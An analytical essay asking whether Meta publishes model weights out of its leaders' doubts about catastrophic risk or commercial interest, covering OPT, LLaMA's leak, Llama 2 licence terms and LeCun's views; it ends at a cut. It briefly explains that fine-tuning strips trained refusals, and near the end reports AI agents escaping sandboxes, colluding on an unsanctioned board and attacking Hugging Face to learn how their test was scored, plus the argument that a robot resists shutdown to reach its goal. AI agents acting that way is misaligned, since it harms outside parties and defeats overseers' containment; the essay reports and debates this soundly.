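# Why Meta releases AI model weights: its leaders' doubts about catastrophic risk or its commercial position

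## Open weights and the two explanations of Meta's policy

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began publishing its large language models in 2022. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code. Meta offered them free, first to researchers and from 2023 to most businesses as well. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their strongest models on their own servers and sold access. In April 2026 Meta kept its own flagship closed. It resumed free releases between August and October of that year, but not of its most capable model.

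People usually explain Meta's release of model weights in one of two ways. The first is that its leaders saw little danger in it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for many years, both played down catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. The second is that giving models away suited Meta commercially because it earns its money from other products.

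### What publishing the weights means

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with a large set of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts each weight slightly, many times, until the predictions fit the training text. The code that runs the calculation is short by comparison, so most of what a developer has paid for is in the weights.

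Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its maker's knowledge. The hardware needed varies widely. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters (another word for the weights) and fits on a home computer with one consumer graphics card, according to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026). Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, which fill about 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory.

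Someone who has the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples to adapt the weights to a new task, such as working with a hospital's notes or a company's own code. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, either by having it imitate sample answers or by rewarding good results. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A model refuses to help with a weapon because its maker trained it to refuse, and that training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned. Somebody who has the weights can train the refusals away, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost, and can leave out any filter that the maker would have run alongside the model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training for this reason, which may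 raise the effort an abuser needs but cannot prevent people from retraining the weights.

Meta also cannot undo a release. On the first day people could download Muse Spark Open from Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and every download is a complete copy. Meta could take down its own files or sue a user who broke the licence, but it cannot reach copies on private disks. Developers of closed models, as TIME noted in July 2024, can monitor how people use their systems and bar bad actors. They can also release the weights later, so even a developer with mild doubts has some reason to wait.

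Meta usually calls these releases "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of that term, has objected since Llama 2. An open source licence may not discriminate against groups of users or fields of use, and the Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* faulted Meta's licence on both counts. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023), developers could not use Llama 2 to train other language models, and a firm whose service had more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence from Meta. Hardly any firms except Meta's largest rivals are that big, so the threshold is hard to read as a safety measure. Besides a free licence and the weights, the Initiative's later definition for AI requires detailed information about the training data and the complete source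 code, according to Tech Monitor. A Meta spokesperson, Faith Eischen, replied in remarks carried by OODA Loop: "There is no single open source AI definition." Muse Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, which the Initiative accepts, but users do not get everything that went into the model, as the Bloomberg reporters Griffin and Wagner pointed out in *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. "Open weights" is the more exact term for all of these models. It means that anyone, or nearly anyone, can download the weights, usually under a licence with conditions.

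### Who decides at Meta

Zuckerberg has final control of Meta. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists him as holding 60.8 per cent of the total voting power on 1 April 2026. He owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. Based on the share counts in the same document, he holds only about 13.5 per cent of the company's stock. The board recommended a vote against a 2026 shareholder proposal that challenged this two-class structure, and no such proposal can pass unless he wants it to.

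For a long time, the board's formal role was limited. Under Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025), the directors advise management, monitor its performance and appoint the chief executive. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg announced that the independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. This is a real constraint on paper, but Zuckerberg casts most of the votes in elections for the directors who would enforce it.

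Three groups under Zuckerberg have built the models. LeCun founded FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, in 2013, and it produced OPT and the first Llama. He argued publicly for years that fears of AI catastrophe were misplaced. In 2023 Zuckerberg set up a product group for generative AI, which took over Llama starting with the second version. Meta Superintelligence Labs, set up in 2025 under chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, builds the Muse models.

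### Main releases, 2022 to 2026

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) gives the terms of the newest closed model in the table. "Closed" means outsiders can use the model only through Meta's apps or its paid interface.

| Date | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | OPT | Open, for research | Non-commercial; largest version on request |
| February 2023 | Llama | Open, for approved researchers | Non-commercial |
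| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open | Commercial use, with the 700-million-user limit |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Open | Commercial use, same limit |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open | Commercial use, same limit |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open | Same limit; no rights to the multimodal models for users based in the EU |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | No weights |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0 |
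| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Meta's paid interface and its coding product, Muse Code |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Muse Model License, with limited commercial terms |

### Belief, business and habit

A leader who thinks that present models cannot cause a catastrophe will reject the main argument against publishing them. Zuckerberg went further. In his open letter of July 2024, which TIME summarised, he argued that outside scrutiny makes open models safer against accidents, and that governments and large companies could restrain misusers because they have more computing power. In his August 2026 essay, he wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". For someone who believes this, publishing a model is itself a safety measure. His shareholder votes also let him act on the belief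 at a cost that shareholders elsewhere might refuse to accept. The strongest version of the belief explanation therefore includes both his lack of worry about catastrophe and his conviction that concentrated control over AI is the greater danger.

The commercial explanation doesn't depend on what Meta's leaders believe about catastrophic risk. Meta took in $200.97 billion in 2025 and wrote in its proxy statement that "our business model is ads so our services can be free." Such a company loses few sales by giving a model away, and widely available cheap models lower the cost of building its own products while undercutting what its rivals sell. TIME reported that Llama had put competitors under financial pressure. Unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Meta had no cloud business through which to offer its models, as Columbia Journalism Review observed, so it stood to gain from letting other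 companies' clouds host Llama. Doubters in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) thought that Meta had simply arrived late and wanted to open up the competition. Zuckerberg gave a business motive himself in the 2024 letter, where he complained about Apple's power over what Meta can build for the iPhone. If the commercial explanation is right, Meta should release the weights of fewer models once it has models it can sell. Griffin and Wagner described roughly that shift, to a new generation of models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for.

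A third explanation, in which strategy plays little part, is that Meta may have released OPT and the first Llama simply because research laboratories share their results. FAIR recruited academics, whose careers depend on published work, and letting them publish papers, code and models could attract people who might otherwise have stayed at a university. Meta had also shared much of its other technology for years, as Columbia Journalism Review noted. This explanation fits 2022 well but is less convincing for the later releases. Those came from a product group that was spending far more money, so somebody with authority must have wanted them, and researchers' habits cannot by themselves explain why.

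### A rule for the decision

A simple rule helps to keep these accounts apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody at Meta need ever have written down anything like it. A company releases the weights if

G > S + L + (p × C)

Here G is what the company gains from openness, including cheaper technology, goodwill and recruits. S is the sales it gives up, and L is the value of the lead it loses when competitors study the model. The last term is expected harm, where p is the leader's estimate of the chance that the release contributes to a disaster, and C is what the disaster would cost the company in lawsuits, regulation and reputation. Suppose C is 1,000, with this and all amounts below in millions of dollars.

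| Case | G | S | L | p × C | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm leader (p = 1%), little to sell | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 | Release |
| Worried leader (p = 10%), same business | 100 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 130 | Withhold |
| Leader who sees no risk (p = 0), little gain from openness | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 | Withhold |
| Calm leader (p = 1%), valuable sales at stake | 100 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 120 | Withhold |

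The first two cases differ only in the leader's opinion about catastrophic risk, and that opinion decides whether the model is released. In the third case the leader has no concern about catastrophe and still keeps the model closed, because openness brings in too little. Doubts about catastrophe can at most remove the catastrophe term from the right-hand side, which permits a release but doesn't provide a motive for one. The motive has to come from the left-hand side, from G or from something else that the leader values.

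Zuckerberg's conviction about concentrated power could be that something else. Its worth to him, B, is added to G. In the third case, a B of 15 would raise the left side to 35, above the total cost of 30, and Meta would release the model at a commercial loss. In the belief explanation, then, thinking AI fairly harmless permits a release, whereas thinking closed AI dangerous can motivate one.

An outsider also learns little about a leader's beliefs from a release. In the first case the company would release at any p below 7 per cent, whether its leader put the risk at one in a thousand or one in twenty. Even a high p may not prevent a release, because a company never pays for all the damage a catastrophe does. If Meta expected to bear only $200 million of it, the worried leader in the second case would face a total cost of 50 and would release after all. As long as belief and commercial interest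 both favour openness, an outsider cannot tell from the releases alone which one explains them.

### Evidence that could separate them

Public statements are weaker evidence than they might seem. In the 2024 letter, according to TIME, Zuckerberg suggested that closed developers' warnings about open models might be motivated by their interest in selling access. The suspicion is fair, but it applies equally to reassurances from a company that profits from openness.

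A change in only one of the two factors would be better evidence. If Meta's sales prospects grew while its leaders' views stayed the same, and releases then stopped, business would be the better explanation. Leaders' views would be the better explanation if releases stopped after someone worried about risk replaced a sceptic and the business did not change. Meta's history is harder to interpret because several things changed within about a year. It got a new laboratory with new leadership, lost LeCun, and began to sell access to its models. Those models also became more capable, which can raise p even for a leader whose general outlook has not changed.

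Emails, board papers or release reviews that executives wrote for colleagues before a decision could help distinguish the two explanations. They would show which considerations people raised and whether anyone quantified lost sales or misuse. These records are also biased, because executives at large companies know that a court may one day read what they write.

Acts that cost Meta money are also evidence of its motives. If Meta withheld a model that it would have profited from publishing, concern about harm would be a likely reason. If it published a model that it could have sold at a high price, and got little in return, the commercial account would not fully explain the decision, and something like B would have to explain the rest. Most of what Meta has done has cost it less than that. In October 2026 it gave up some revenue by publishing a version of Muse Spark 1.2, but it kept back the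 more capable Muse Wonder, which it had put on sale three days earlier.

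## From research releases to Llama 2, 2022 to 2023

### OPT-175B and its logbook

In May 2022 a team at Meta released OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). The team built the largest to match GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through a paid interface. Every model up to 66 billion parameters was available for download. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for the 175-billion-parameter model, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

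Besides the weights, the team published its training code and a day-to-day logbook of the training, which ran on 992 Nvidia chips. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. When the model's errors suddenly grew, the researchers learned to go back to an earlier saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments to the weights. They also named the text collections they had used, which included books, news stories and Reddit threads. All of this could have saved a competitor time and money, so a company guarding a technical lead would have had reason to keep it private.

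Zhang and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to study large models. People could pay for GPT-3's answers but could not examine its weights, which made it hard to find out why such models produced biased or false text. They argued that the research community as a whole should define risk and harm, and that it needed models to study in order to do so. They also wanted to save the energy others would use repeating the work. They put OPT-175B's emissions at 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with an estimated 500 for GPT-3.

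"OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models" reports that Meta's largest OPT model produced toxic text more readily than the OpenAI and Google models it was compared with, and showed more stereotyped associations than OpenAI's in almost every category. Meta's researchers had left out the usual remedies because they wanted a replica of GPT-3. They also reported that the model easily got stuck repeating itself. They called the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and limited the largest model to research so that people could measure its limitations before businesses used such models. Concern about insults, prejudice and falsehood therefore shaped this release, but the researchers didn't need a view on human extinction to share a model this limited.

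A purely commercial motive does not easily explain OPT. Meta released it six months before ChatGPT, when Meta had no chatbot to promote. If Meta had wanted to take customers from OpenAI, it would have let businesses use the model, but the licence forbade that. A broader commercial explanation is still possible, because openness helped Meta to hire. Goldman (2024) reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that when Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun's first question was whether the company would publish its work. Zuckerberg told him not to worry, since the company already published its platform software. The analyst Yoram Wurmser similarly said in GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* that Meta liked to present itself as technically open, unlike Apple. But if "commercial" includes the goodwill of academics, the explanation fits almost anything a company does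 with its research, so OPT is not evidence for or against it.

### Galactica and the first LLaMA

In November 2022 FAIR put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model it had trained on scientific texts. It also gave outsiders free access to the model itself. Galactica cited papers that did not exist, on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass. Goldman reports that Meta's researchers took the demonstration down after three days of intense criticism. Twelve days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up but spread around the world within weeks.

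Meta was more careful with its next model, LLaMA, which it announced in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta offered no commercial licence. VentureBeat reported that Meta decided on applications case by case and that it approved a Stanford group, which used LLaMA to build a model called Alpaca. When someone asked LeCun on X why access was so limited, he replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face".

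LeCun was complaining about the critics, and plainly did not think they had been right about the danger. In the previous section's rule, C includes damage to a company's reputation, which critics can cause even when a model has hurt nobody. Meta therefore restricted LLaMA even though its chief scientist thought the alarm about Galactica was absurd. This counts against any simple version of the belief explanation, in which leaders publish models unless they are worried about the danger.

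GZERO Media, relying on earlier reporting, says that LeCun proposed an open release and Meta's legal team warned that it could bring more trouble from regulators. Zuckerberg sided with LeCun because Meta needed talent and attention after ChatGPT. According to Windows Central, LeCun later said he had agreed to build a language model for Zuckerberg only if it would be open source and free. Meta released the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, so either it did not fully meet that condition at first or LeCun remembers the agreement as simpler than it was. His account at least suggests that Meta accepted openness to keep a senior scientist on the project, a motive that combines its leaders' beliefs with its commercial interests.

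The restriction lasted about a week. Someone posted the full model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried the files, with little effect. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that trying to contain the model "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". The takedown requests are some evidence that Meta didn't welcome the leak, even though it released Llama 2 five months later. But they took little effort to send, and a legal department might have sent them routinely.

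### The senators' letter

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In a letter dated 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), they asked Zuckerberg to explain Meta's release of a powerful AI model. They accepted that open models could help researchers find flaws and could keep a few large companies from dominating AI. But they objected that Meta had given thousands of strangers access to the model with little sign of having thought about it first. They wrote that Meta called the episode a leak but should have known that the model would spread.

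In the letter, the senators said that ChatGPT had refused to write a note from someone posing as a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA had written it. They said that LLaMA would also answer requests involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They found no meaningful risk assessment in the published documents, which offered little beyond measurements of bias. OpenAI, they noted, had published longer safety documents for its closed models. They also noted that LeCun had called open models key to Meta's commercial success, which made them less willing to accept research as the whole reason for the release.

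They asked Meta to explain by 15 June whom it had consulted about the danger of a leak, why it had not kept the model on its own servers and let researchers query it there, and whether it had any policy for deciding when a model was too capable to publish. Written answers would be better evidence about Meta's motives than most of what its executives have said since. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach".

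The senators wrote about spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy, but did not mention mass death or loss of control. So even Meta's critics in Congress were mostly asking it to weigh ordinary crime, and an executive could take those harms seriously while dismissing catastrophic risk entirely.

### The argument inside Meta over Llama 2

Meta had learned from the leak how much people wanted a model they could run and adapt themselves. For instance, a law firm could train it on legal work and own the result, and a health company could keep patients' data on its own machines. Goldman reports that requests went directly to Zuckerberg, LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. The leaders then held weekly calls about whether to open the next version.

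LeCun described those calls in June 2026, after he had left Meta, at VivaTech, a Paris technology conference that Fortune (2026) also covered. In a transcript on Dailymotion, he recalls about 40 people, from the leadership down, debating the question with Zuckerberg every week. LeCun argued "vehemently" for release, and he says Bosworth also supported it. According to Goldman, so did Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR. She and LeCun believed an open Llama 2 would improve faster and at lower cost, and could help Meta catch up with competitors that were well ahead.

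The opponents are harder to identify. Goldman mentions "other execs" without naming them, but she does give the objections:

- Customers who had got used to a free product might never pay for one.
- Meta could face legal trouble if somebody used the model for hacking.
- Galactica and the first LLaMA had already brought it public embarrassment.

The first objection is about lost sales (S in the rule), and the other two are about harm a release might do to Meta. In favor of release, the hope of catching up is part of G, the gain from openness. L, the value of a lead that competitors could copy, was small because Meta was behind, and the leak had made it smaller by making a similar model available to everyone. Nobody in these accounts argues about catastrophic risk. Some of the 40 probably raised it, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement on the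 risk of extinction from AI at the end of May 2023. If they did, it made too little impression for LeCun or Goldman's other interviewees to mention it.

Zuckerberg made the decision. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the new generative AI group, told Goldman that Zuckerberg spoke to "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle". LeCun quoted the outcome to Goldman as "Okay, we're just going to do it". In Paris, he described it as an announcement that Meta would open Llama 2, followed by "Tell me how." French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* repeats the second version. Both versions come from LeCun, who was on the winning side and by 2026 had reasons to remember Meta's open period fondly. Al-Dahle supports the claim that Zuckerberg consulted widely, but there is no independent witness to what finally persuaded him.

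Zuckerberg's remarks from those weeks are limited evidence of his motives. In June 2023, at an internal meeting and on Lex Fridman's podcast, he answered worries about safety by saying that current models were limited and that Google and OpenAI had much larger ones. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that he was willing to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond that of humans. He therefore thought this model was not dangerous but left open the possibility that AI could be. He gave this view of the model before the release, when he could still have been proved wrong. Fortune (2023) reported that month that LeCun was attacking proposals to license the training of very large models.

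This is decent evidence that Zuckerberg thought Llama 2 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though that belief only removes an objection to releasing it. The timing favours the commercial explanation. Meta had held much the same opinion of the danger in February, when it released LLaMA only to researchers. The main changes by July were that Meta had seen the demand for the model and was under more pressure to catch up with ChatGPT.

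Power inside the company was also shifting from research to products. Zuckerberg had set up Al-Dahle's group after the first LLaMA to get models into Meta's products quickly. The Decoder, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, says Meta was moving people and hardware from research to this work, and the group drew more than 2,000 internal applications. Six of the 14 LLaMA authors and eight of the 19 OPT authors had left or were about to leave. LeCun and Pineau could still argue for openness, but they needed Zuckerberg to agree that it would be good for Meta.

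The best-known court records come from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case brought by writers including Sarah Silverman, and they concern Llama's training data rather than the decision to publish the weights. PetaPixel's *Meta Discussed Using Copyrighted Content for AI Training Purposes, Lawsuit Reveals* (2025) describes employees discussing the ethics of downloading pirated books, and earlier filings alleged that Zuckerberg had approved the use of such material. The summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) confirms that Meta trained versions of Llama on books from "shadow libraries", which offer copies without regard to copyright. The OPT team had listed its sources of text, but Meta did not disclose the datasets behind Llama 2. Goldman treats the data as a competitive asset that Meta wanted to protect. The lawsuit provides a second reason not to disclose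 the datasets, since copyright holders could have used a list of sources to identify whom to sue.

### What Zuckerberg told investors

On an earnings call on 26 April 2023, after the leak and before the decision on Llama 2, Zuckerberg explained to investors why Meta shared its AI tools. He said that some competitors had reason to keep their software to themselves because they sold cloud computing, which Meta did not. Meta would do better if the whole industry standardised on the tools it used, because it could then benefit from other people's improvements. He cited Open Compute, the project through which Meta shares its data centre designs, as a case where wider use had also brought down costs.

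If a student publishes a way to run Llama with half the memory, Meta can use it on its own servers, where it runs Llama on a vastly larger scale. If the student had developed the method for another company's model, Meta's engineers would first have had to adapt it, and it might not have worked. David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta, described this benefit more critically, telling GZERO Media that openness "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta".

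Under the Llama 2 licence, people own the modifications they make and don't have to share them with Meta. So Meta was relying on hobbyists, academics and companies to publish what they found, as many were already doing with the leaked model.

Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to stress profit on an earnings call. He also had a reason to stress progress in his Facebook post announcing Llama 2, where he wrote that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress", according to Fortune (2023). But his April statement on the call is more useful than most such remarks because he made it before the release and tied it to a feature of Meta's business that anyone could check.

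### Whom the licence kept out

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter. Under the best-known restriction in the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (Meta, 2023), a company needed separate permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. Meta could grant or refuse permission as it liked. Only user numbers from June 2023 mattered, so a start-up that later grew past 700 million users would keep its rights to Llama 2.

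Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough*, identified the social networks that the clause appeared to cover. Snapchat had about 750 million monthly users, forecasters expected TikTok to reach 834 million that year, and WeChat had passed 700 million in 2016. Meta seems to have chosen a threshold just below Snapchat's total with specific competitors in mind. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that Meta had probably done "some competitive research". Meta declined to comment. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) likewise described the licence as open to everyone except very large rivals.

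Zuckerberg gave a somewhat different explanation on the next earnings call, on 26 July. He said the clause was aimed at the largest companies with public clouds, naming Microsoft, Amazon and Google. He thought Meta should get a share of the revenue if they resold access to Llama, though he did not expect much in the near term. Microsoft and Amazon both offered Llama 2 at its launch, so the clause was not simply a ban. It let Meta refuse a social network and charge a cloud company, and Zuckerberg was open about its commercial purpose.

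The clause did not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Lambert said ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million monthly users, and Anthropic was smaller still. Another term barred anyone from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except one derived from Llama 2. This ruled out distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The term applied to OpenAI and Google, but also to a university group with a small model of its own. It kept improvements within the Llama family, where they would be most useful to Meta.

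The third set of restrictions, the acceptable use policy, was the only one about harm. It prohibited terrorism, child abuse material, malware, fraud and disinformation, along with military uses, nuclear applications, weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure. It did not name biological or chemical weapons, although the American arms-export rules it cited cover some of them. People had to give Meta their contact details and accept the terms before downloading. "The threat of lawsuit is the enforcement," Harris told GZERO Media. The outlet thought this threat might deter Google or TikTok but was unlikely to stop criminals or hostile governments. Goldman cites a November 2024 Reuters report that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama.

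| Term in the Llama 2 licence | Whom it restricted | Whom it hardly affected | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed above 700 million monthly users | Giant social networks and cloud companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, start-ups, universities | Kept, with a new cut-off date for each version |
| No use of the model or its outputs to improve other language models | Anyone building a separate language model | Businesses that only used or adapted Llama | Dropped with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 |
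| Acceptable use policy | Users whom Meta could identify and sue | Anonymous or hostile users | Kept |

Pineau defended the use of a special licence in an October 2023 interview (techyes, 2023). She said AI models brought more risks than ordinary software and existing licences did not cover those risks, such as legal liability if a model produced something that infringed copyright. The Llama 2 licence reflects the same concern about liability. It gave no warranty, required users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use, and ended the rights of any licensee who sued Meta for infringement over the model or its outputs.

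The terms fit the commercial explanation better than a wish to prevent harm. Meta wrote its most precise restrictions for competitors, who have lawyers and would obey them, and restricted dangerous users only through a list of prohibitions that it could rarely enforce. A company seriously worried about misuse would have cared more about who received the weights than about how many customers the recipients had. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told Robison that Meta wanted to become the default provider and make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price. Allowing free commercial use served that aim directly, which OPT's licence could not have done.

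Zuckerberg's stated dislike of concentrated power fits only part of the licence. The 700-million clause is compatible with it, since someone who thinks a few companies should not control AI might well withhold a free model from the largest of them, even though Zuckerberg explained the clause to investors as a matter of revenue. The ban on improving other models is much harder to reconcile with that dislike, because small laboratories that wanted to train independent alternatives to the big companies' models were among those the ban hurt most.

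A year later, Meta removed the ban on using Llama's outputs to train other models. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* kept the 700-million-user clause but allowed such training, provided that developers put "Llama" at the start of the name of any resulting model they distributed. This gave smaller developers more freedom, and Meta got advertising from the models they made. By then Meta had a version with 405 billion parameters, which was too large for most people to run, and its answers were most valuable as training material for smaller models. The old ban would have prevented one of its main uses. The Llama 3.2 licence kept the size limit but reset the date on which Meta counted users, so a company that had grown past 700 million users since the previous version would now have to ask Meta for permission.

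## Yann LeCun's arguments against catastrophic risk and his influence at Meta

While LeCun was pressing Zuckerberg to open Llama 2, he was the best-known scientist to dismiss the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quoted him calling such a threat "preposterously ridiculous". He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Both now disagree with him, and Hinton has put the odds of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2026).

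LeCun said in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, that he had no doubt machines would one day match humans in every domain. He has several reasons for thinking this will not end in disaster, and they have different implications for publishing weights.

### Language models and world models

A world model, in LeCun's sense, predicts what will follow from an action. If s is the present state of the world and a is something the system might do, the model calculates

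next state = f(s, a)

A system with such a model can plan by predicting the results of many sequences of actions, comparing those results with its goal and carrying out the best sequence. For example, a robot could work out that it has to open a cupboard before it can take out a cup, even in a kitchen it has never been in.

LeCun argues that large language models cannot do this because they learn only to predict the next word. He gave his reasons in a July 2025 interview with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, which appears in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). A model can give each possible next word a probability because the list of words is finite, but nobody can list the possible next frames of a video, and much of their detail, such as the texture of a carpet, is unpredictable. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), reduces a scene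 to an abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable details, then predicts the next description. He also objected that a language model uses the same amount of computation on each word, however hard the question. eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* quotes him calling the idea of extending language models to human-level intelligence "complete nonsense".

Hinton has answered that a model can predict the next word very well only if it understands what the text is about. But even if LeCun is right about understanding, a system doesn't need all-round intelligence to be dangerous. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that capable models could help people turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defences would take years. Such a model would need to be good at biology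 but not at everyday physical tasks.

The systems of 2026 strengthen this reply. In July, OpenAI's agents, language models that act on computers by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts many open models. Such an attack takes a series of steps that each depend on the last, and the agents carried it out without learning physics from video. The complaint about fixed computation is also weaker now, because current models write out long chains of reasoning and so use more computation on harder questions.

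LeCun has partly allowed for this. He told Manyika that some systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, and that these are "no longer pure LLMs". For programs and mathematical proofs, a computer can check the candidates itself. According to French Tech Journal, he accepted at VivaTech in June 2026 that language models were superhuman at some coding. He may still be right that robots need something like JEPA. But if every system that learns to plan stops counting as a language model, nobody can use his claim about language models to judge whether a laboratory's next product will be safe.

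### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun's second reason, which would apply to any AI design, is that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate. In an October 2023 interview with the *Financial Times*, he argued that if the cleverest people wanted power over everyone else, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. LeCun attributes the human desire to dominate to our evolution as a social species, a history that machines do not share.

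Hinton's best reply, which he has made since leaving Google in 2023, is that even without any such appetite, a system that can set its own intermediate goals will find that more control helps with almost anything it has to do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point to LeCun in an online debate in 2019: a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without building in safeguards.

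The Hugging Face attack is a partial test of LeCun's arguments. When Forlini (2026) asked him about it for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published on 1 October, he said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." METR, an independent evaluator, had investigated the attack in August 2026 and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test they were taking.

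OpenAI had set a test, and hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to do better on it. Nothing in this suggests ambition, so LeCun can fairly say that the agents did not want to dominate anyone. He calls them obedient, but that does not make the episode less worrying, because it is close to what Hinton and Russell had warned about, which is harm done in pursuit of an ordinary goal. His main disagreement with them is over whether engineers can reliably prevent such harm.

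### Guardrails and the comparison with aircraft

LeCun thinks they can. He set out a design in 2022, in a paper called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and has defended it in interviews since. The system uses its world model to predict the result of each possible plan, then chooses the plan with the lowest total of

task cost + guardrail cost

The task cost measures how far a plan falls short of what the user wants. The guardrail cost penalises harm, and the designers fix part of it so that training cannot change it. Suppose a robot can fetch coffee in 10 seconds by a route on which it would hit somebody, or in 30 seconds by a clear route. If each second adds 1 to the total and a collision adds 1,000, the totals are 1,010 and 30, so the robot takes the slower route. LeCun regards this approach as safer than that of today's chatbots, which have only their trained refusals,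 because his system cannot choose a plan without counting the penalty.

The penalty works only if the system predicts the harm and the designers have defined that harm properly. If the robot's world model misses the person, the totals become 10 and 30 and the robot takes the short route. Bengio has compared the problem of definition with writing laws for companies, which look for profitable things that lawmakers forgot to forbid. A more capable planner searches through more plans and is therefore more likely to find one that scores well but has bad results. LeCun told Thompson that designing such objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem".

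He nevertheless compared the likely danger with that of jetliners, which engineers have made extremely safe. Thompson pointed out that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI hardly at all. Aircraft also became safe partly because investigators found the causes of crashes and regulators grounded the aircraft model until its maker had fixed the problem. Learning from accidents in this way requires most of humanity to survive them.

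LeCun's explanation of the 2026 incidents doesn't help his comparison. He told Forlini that they were "totally preventable", that OpenAI's sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain the agents) were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack. They may be right, but LeCun's reassurance depends on competent engineers building these systems, and he is saying that one of the richest laboratories in the world did not build a secure sandbox. His account is much better evidence that people could make AI safe than that they will.

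### Control of AI by a few firms

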